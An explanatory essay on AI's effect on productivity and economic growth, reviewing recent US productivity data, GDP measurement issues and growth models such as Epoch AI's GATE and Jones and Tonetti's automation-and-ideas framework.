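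Their projection for the future covers all intangible capital, including designs, marketing and research. Let $\omega$ be the share of the economy that produces it, $d$ the extra TFP growth that AI brings to this production, and $s_L$ the labour share. The long-run gain in labour productivity growth is

$$\omega d + \frac{\omega d}{s_L}$$

The first term is the production effect, and the second is the extra investment when this kind of capital becomes cheaper to make. For the United States, they use a 15% share, 2.5 points of extra TFP growth and a labour share of 0.6, which gives 0.375 + 0.625 = 1 point a year. For Europe, a 10% share and 1 point of extra growth give about 0.3. Only the first term is TFP, so the US projection includes just under 0.4 points of TFP growth, within the range of the task-based estimates.

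The 2.5 points come from software, where TFP growth exceeded that of the whole business sector by 2.1 points before 2017 and by 4.7 points afterwards. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole increase to generative AI, and assume that it will raise TFP growth in marketing and design by as much. If only software benefited, with a share of 5%, the gain would be 0.33 points instead of 1. They don't say how long the economy would take to reach the higher growth rate.

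### Recent US productivity

US labour productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6% for that quarter alone, with only 0.3% in manufacturing, but single quarters vary too much to be informative. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 2.5% a year since the start of 2023, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004.

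Some of this may come from people and machines working harder. A restaurant on a busy night serves more meals with the same cooks and ovens, so its measured TFP rises although it has no new technology. Economists at the San Francisco Fed estimate how intensively businesses use their workers and equipment, partly from changes in hours per worker, and subtract this from TFP growth. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly TFP series, updated in August 2026, shows these annualised rates:

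| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.3% | 1.1% |
| Change in utilisation | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| **Adjusted TFP growth** | **2.4%** | **0.3%** | **−2.1%** | **−2.2%** | **−0.4%** |

It is hard to believe that American businesses became worse at turning inputs into output, as the last row implies if taken literally, and a series that swings by more than four points within a year must contain a lot of noise. Even so, it provides no evidence of an AI boom.

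Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, thinks the productivity boom has begun. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. Statisticians had just cut their count of new jobs in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output was still growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that firms were moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but he wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. The official figure for productivity growth in private non-farm business in 2025, published later, was 2.2%.

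The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a different explanation in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. It argues that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, and have since let their workforces shrink. A worker with little to do adds to hours but not to output, so losing that worker produces a one-time increase in measured productivity. CSIS points out that output has grown at about its pre-pandemic pace while growth in labour input has slowed by 1.3 points a year. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5%.

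CSIS then tested both explanations across industries. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut labour after 2022, or where productivity growth picked up. Keeping too many workers through 2021 did predict the later labour cuts.

This is the best evidence against an AI boom so far, but the industry data end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. The comparison with the 1990s is also weaker than it looks, because hours should fall even in a real boom if AI replaces workers instead of making them more useful. A large gain in one industry could also easily go unnoticed in a comparison across all of them. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. But technology companies overhired during the pandemic, so even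 this gain could come from either AI or the correction of that overhiring.

CSIS's account also helps explain the rise in capital deepening that Sytsma found. According to CSIS, total capital input has been growing more slowly than before the pandemic. Capital per hour worked can still grow faster if growth in hours has slowed even more, so some of the rise may come from weak hiring rather than the data-centre boom.

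San Francisco Fed researchers quoted in Bove (2026) think today could resemble the mid-1990s, when a productivity boom was starting but did not yet show in the data. The US government's budget forecasters already assume some gain from AI. CSIS calculates that federal borrowing over ten years would be about $2.2 trillion higher if the part of the recent pickup due to slower labour growth proved temporary.

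### Firms and data centres

Companies' own reports are mixed. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though investors like to hear about AI. Most executives surveyed by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

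One likely reason is that few firms use AI heavily. Bontadini and colleagues cite a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI in 2024, but a company can report using AI if only one department has a chatbot. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Low use is consistent with AI having a small effect on productivity, but also with the effect arriving later.

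Spending on AI, by contrast, is easy to see in investment data. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, report that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. Most other investment was weak, so information technology accounted for more than all of the growth in private fixed investment.

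Much less of this reaches GDP, which counts only what a country produces. If an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. Neither figure is a gain in TFP. The imported servers still count as capital input, so they slightly lower TFP until they produce something that customers pay for.

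### What GDP misses

GDP could also be missing gains that have already happened. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate US AI output, adjusted for quality. They start from data centres' electricity use, work out how many hours of computing it supports, and value those hours at rental prices. This gives $90 billion of computing in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

The estimate then adjusts for the falling price of a given level of AI performance. The price per word fragment falls by about 97% a year, but answers also become about 2.2 times as long, so the price per answer falls by about 94%. A dollar therefore buys roughly 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. With spending up about 2.4-fold, the quantity of AI answers grew about 39-fold in 2025. Total AI output, which also includes the training of new models, grew by more than 2,000%, as training improved more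 slowly.

GDP shows almost none of this improvement in quality, mostly for the good reason that businesses buy many AI services as inputs to other products. If statisticians decided that a law firm's AI service had become 16 times better, the AI company's real output and the law firm's real inputs would both rise, and GDP would stay the same unless the firm's clients got more or better legal work. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvement in quality reached final products, it would have added 2 points to GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They call this an upper bound, and the true figure is probably far lower, because a model that is 16 times cheaper for the same test score is not 16 times as useful.

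The problem is more serious for products that people buy directly. A personal subscription to Microsoft 365 cost $70 a year for a long time, and since January 2025 the AI features have cost another $30. Statisticians have to decide how much of the $30 pays for a better product and how much is inflation. If they count too much as inflation, they underestimate real output. Free chatbots are even harder to measure because there is no price to adjust. If a free chatbot replaces a paid tax adviser, the advice no longer counts toward GDP, although people still get it.

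Economists also worried that statisticians were missing gains from the internet and smartphones. Korinek and McKelvey cite research which found that statisticians did miss some, but far too little to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. They don't think AI is distorting the headline figures much yet, but they expect a larger problem if it comes to replace human labour, because the value of earlier digital products depended on people having time to use them.

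GDP can also rise while people become worse off. Acemoglu illustrates this with an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, who asked students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for a month. On average, students wanted about $53 to leave by themselves, but would have paid about $19 for everyone at their university to leave, themselves included. Many used the apps mainly because everyone else did. Acemoglu treats the $53 as the product's contribution to GDP and the $19 as the harm it does. If AI raised GDP by 2% entirely through products like these, welfare would fall by 2% × 19/53, or 0.72%. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since most uses of AI are very different from these apps.

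## Growth models in which AI replaces labour

Economists who forecast TFP usually take the number of workers as given. That makes sense for people, since raising and training a worker takes about twenty years. But if AI systems could do people's jobs, a company could add more of them by buying chips. Critics of the TFP forecasts argue that output could then grow very quickly with hardly any growth in TFP.

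Suppose AI has taken over so much work that capital earns 60% of national income. In one year, capital (including the chips and software that do the work) grows by 40%, TFP grows by 1% and human hours stay flat. Solow's equation gives

$$0.6 \times 40\% + 0.4 \times 0\% + 1\% = 25\%$$

An economist who looked only at TFP would see a fairly ordinary year.

Moll and Imas get a growth explosion from a textbook version of Solow's model in much the same way, although they doubt that it will happen soon. Normally each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, because there are too few people to work with it. If machines can also do the people's work, doubling the machines doubles output. With full automation, growth is

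$$g = sB - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of output that goes into investment, $B$ is the yearly output from a dollar of capital, and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Full automation isn't enough by itself to raise growth to 30% a year. Suppose a country invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and has $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so that each dollar of capital produces 40 cents a year. These figures are roughly normal for a rich country. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3%. To reach 30%, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year. The 25% example has the same problem, since expanding capital by 40% at today's ratio would use up a whole year's output.

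Explosive growth therefore requires AI hardware that is very cheap for the work it does. That seems possible, given how fast AI has been getting cheaper. Falling chip costs are TFP growth in the chip industry, so growth accounts would record part of the boom as TFP in a country that makes its own chips, but nearly all of it as growth in capital in a country that imports them.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

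Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how this could happen. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and its model connects AI development to the economy in a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips, data centres, and research on hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Using more compute to train AI increases the share of tasks it can do. Using more to run AI increases the number of "digital workers" on those tasks.
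3. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, and part of the output pays for the next round of investment.

In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest and how much to leave for consumption. By default, the planner knows exactly what each investment will yield. Expanding quickly costs extra. Epoch AI left out all TFP growth unrelated to AI, so the simulated growth comes from AI and the investment that follows it.

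*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. For growth above 30%, AI must be able to do 50 to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then add three obstacles to the model: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth is still 12% a year when 40% of tasks are automated, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

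These results are less strange than they look. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. If AI does 30% of tasks at practically no cost and people move to the other 70%, the economy's effective labour rises by a factor of

$$0.7^{-1/(1-0.61)} \approx 2.5$$

That is 20% a year when spread over five years, and output can keep pace if firms also build enough ordinary capital. Over fifty years it is only 1.8% a year, so the speed of automation matters at least as much as the amount.

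GATE's default speed is clearly too fast. The model produces world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Its optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners committed to their Stargate data-centre project. Adding the first two obstacles only lowers optimal investment to about 15% of world output.

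Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years could justify enormous spending. A simpler explanation is that real investors, unlike GATE's planner, don't know that the spending will work. The growth forecast for 2027 also depends on investment that nobody made, so its failure is weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do 30% of tasks.

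Epoch AI also published an outside review of GATE. The reviewer recommended publication but objected that the elasticity between tasks never changes, although an AI that starts out doing routine work for an expert may later supervise or replace the expert. The model also has no new tasks, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge further omissions, including robotics and the time businesses take to adopt a technology.

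The reviewer also objected to the idea that digital labour accumulates. Chips and software accumulate, while people start and stop individual AI workers as needed. This distinction supports the criticism of TFP forecasts, because national accounts treat chips and software as capital.

### When automating research speeds up growth

GATE works mainly through investment, but AI could also speed up growth by finding new ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard equation for this:

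$$\dot{Q} = \bar{q}\, R^{\lambda} Q^{\phi}$$

Here $Q$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot{Q}$ is the number of new ideas each year, $R$ is research input and $\bar{q}$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ is negative if each discovery makes the next one harder. Ideas can grow at a steady rate only if research input keeps growing too:

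$$g_Q = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\, g_R$$

Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Jones and Tonetti set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\phi$ to −2, so research input must grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1%. If AI doubled research input once, the growth rate of ideas would double at first and then gradually return to its old level. The stock of ideas would end up about 1.26 times (the cube root of two) as large as it would have been without the doubling.

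A lasting acceleration requires new ideas to increase research input. Suppose AI does all research, and each 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes chips and algorithms good enough to raise research input by $\theta$%. Growth then feeds on itself and accelerates without limit if

$$\frac{\theta\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1$$

With Jones and Tonetti's values, $\theta$ must be above 3. Below that, the feedback still helps, but each round of discoveries leads to a smaller one.

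Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025), in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, argue that people overrate the economic value of automating research and development (R&D). R&D is only about 3.5% of US GDP, while workers earn about 60%, so automating ordinary jobs affects far more of the economy. They also think research takes such a wide range of skills that an AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs too.

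The comparison of shares leaves out the spillovers from research. Critics also expect AI to automate its own development first, since AI researchers work mostly on computers. Some predict what Potlogea and Ho call a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without more chips or a bigger economy. GATE cannot produce this, so its predictions might be too conservative in that respect.

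Recent evidence supports the critics on the order of events. METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

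That is still far from faster economic growth, however. Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science* (September 2026), surveyed 637 US and UK scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI seems to be producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. In scenarios by Imas and co-authors, described in EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), if AI took over non-physical research work, output would rise 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only double in some other fields.

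### How bottlenecks work over time

Slow laboratories are an example of a more general problem called the Baumol effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) argues that things that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however good people become at everything else.

If an economy spends half its income on tasks whose productivity grows by 20% a year and half on tasks where it grows by 1%, output initially grows by 10.5% a year. But if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task is 0.5, the fast-improving tasks receive only 15% of spending after twenty years, and growth falls to about 4%. After forty years they receive 3%, and growth is 1.6%.

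Automation can prevent this slowdown by moving more tasks into the fast-improving group. Jones and Tonetti measured the past effect of this shift using a model in which a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a person. The switch itself therefore saves nothing, and the gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than a person would. In US private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

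They then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% to almost zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%, and the economy would have lost 87% of its TFP growth. With other elasticities, the loss ranges from 57% to 134%; a loss above 100% means TFP would have fallen.

The 87% relies on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Jones and Tonetti had it list each sector's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. By this measure, the automated share rose from about 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation was only half as high, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the case for a large loss of growth mostly disappears.

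If the estimate is roughly right, it also weakens the claim that TFP misses automation. Firms have been replacing people with machines for decades, and most of the benefit showed up in TFP because official capital measures understated how much the machines improved.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

For the future, Jones and Tonetti combine automation with the idea equation. Better machines help people find ideas, and the ideas improve the machines. They simulate two versions:

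| | Automation continues as before | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Eventual result | Very slow acceleration | Infinite income around 2060 |

A prediction of infinite income means that the model is no longer useful, and it doesn't arise if some essential tasks always need a person. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. The second simulation starts in 2020, but the United States has not sustained growth anywhere near 4.2% since then, so 2060 is better read as forty years after such an acceleration begins.

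Whether growth eventually explodes depends on $\Phi$, which measures how strongly one round of growth feeds the next. When $\Phi$ is below one, growth in income per person eventually settles at

$$g_y = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

where $n$ is population growth, here 1% a year. The first simulation has a $\Phi$ of 0.95, so even this supposedly ordinary future ends with growth of 19% a year, though the economy takes far longer than a century to get there. At 0.90 it would end at 9%. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula gives a $\Phi$ of only about 0.57 if past automation was half as fast as they think, and growth would then settle at 1.3%, below today's rate. The second simulation has a $\Phi$ of 2.06, so growth never settles. The very long-run predictions are therefore fragile, while the prediction of a slow start is sturdier.

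Jones and Tonetti have revised their numbers since the March 2026 draft. In his May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raised growth in the fast simulation to 13% by 2040 and barely changed the slow one. Jones and Tonetti released a new version of the paper in November. According to Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, Jones and Tonetti's model implies that making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them a tenth as productive immediately cuts output by 68%. That fall implies an elasticity of 0.2, compared with 0.3 in the March draft.

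### Why the models disagree

GATE's parameter for substitution between tasks is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1 + 0.65), or about 0.6. Acemoglu uses 0.5. If a third of the economy became infinitely productive and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by 50% with Acemoglu's elasticity and 87% with GATE's. That difference is far too small to explain why Acemoglu's forecast is under 0.1 percentage points a year and GATE's is above 20%. Most of the gap between the forecasts comes from how much work AI takes over and how quickly.

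The elasticity matters more in comparing GATE with Jones and Tonetti, whose value of 0.2 gives a gain of only 11% in the same example. But Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this difference would stop mattering once people no longer do any of the tasks that hold back output. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match typical workers around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

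With full automation, growth in the model depends on how much output machines produce and how much of it people reinvest, whatever the elasticity between human and machine tasks. The forecast for robots is much harder to accept, because it relies on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks and assumes that progress in mostly digital work will carry over to physical work. Robots also have to be manufactured, and Bayesian Investor expects energy and similar limits to replace labour as the bottleneck.

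Jones thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of bottlenecks. Moll and Imas add that this acceleration also requires people to keep spending heavily on the things AI produces. If people instead spend their new wealth on land, live sport or care from other people, GDP will grow more slowly, even if AI can do almost everything else.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

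The American economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), a singularity is a point after which growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus's model reaches one if computers and software can substitute easily for other inputs, with an elasticity above one. Several trends should then appear:

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found |
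|---|---|
| People spend a growing share of income on products that are quickly getting cheaper | No |
| TFP growth speeds up | No |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Wages grow ever faster | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, slowly |

The two positive trends were so slow that a singularity would still have been many decades away.

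Newer data are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of US private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, but computers' share fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. Computer prices fell faster than firms' purchases grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below one. Software earned more, at 6.9% of income in Bontadini and colleagues' estimates for 2017 to 2024. TFP growth has risen since 2019, but only to about its average since 1987.

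But the tests could easily miss a singularity driven by AI. Wages might fall before a singularity if machines can do every job, so slow wage growth is poor evidence against one. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth explodes even though the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one, because firms keep automating more tasks. In their slow simulation, growth eventually explodes if automation is full and falls to 0.5% if it is incomplete, but the two versions follow almost the same path for 75 years.
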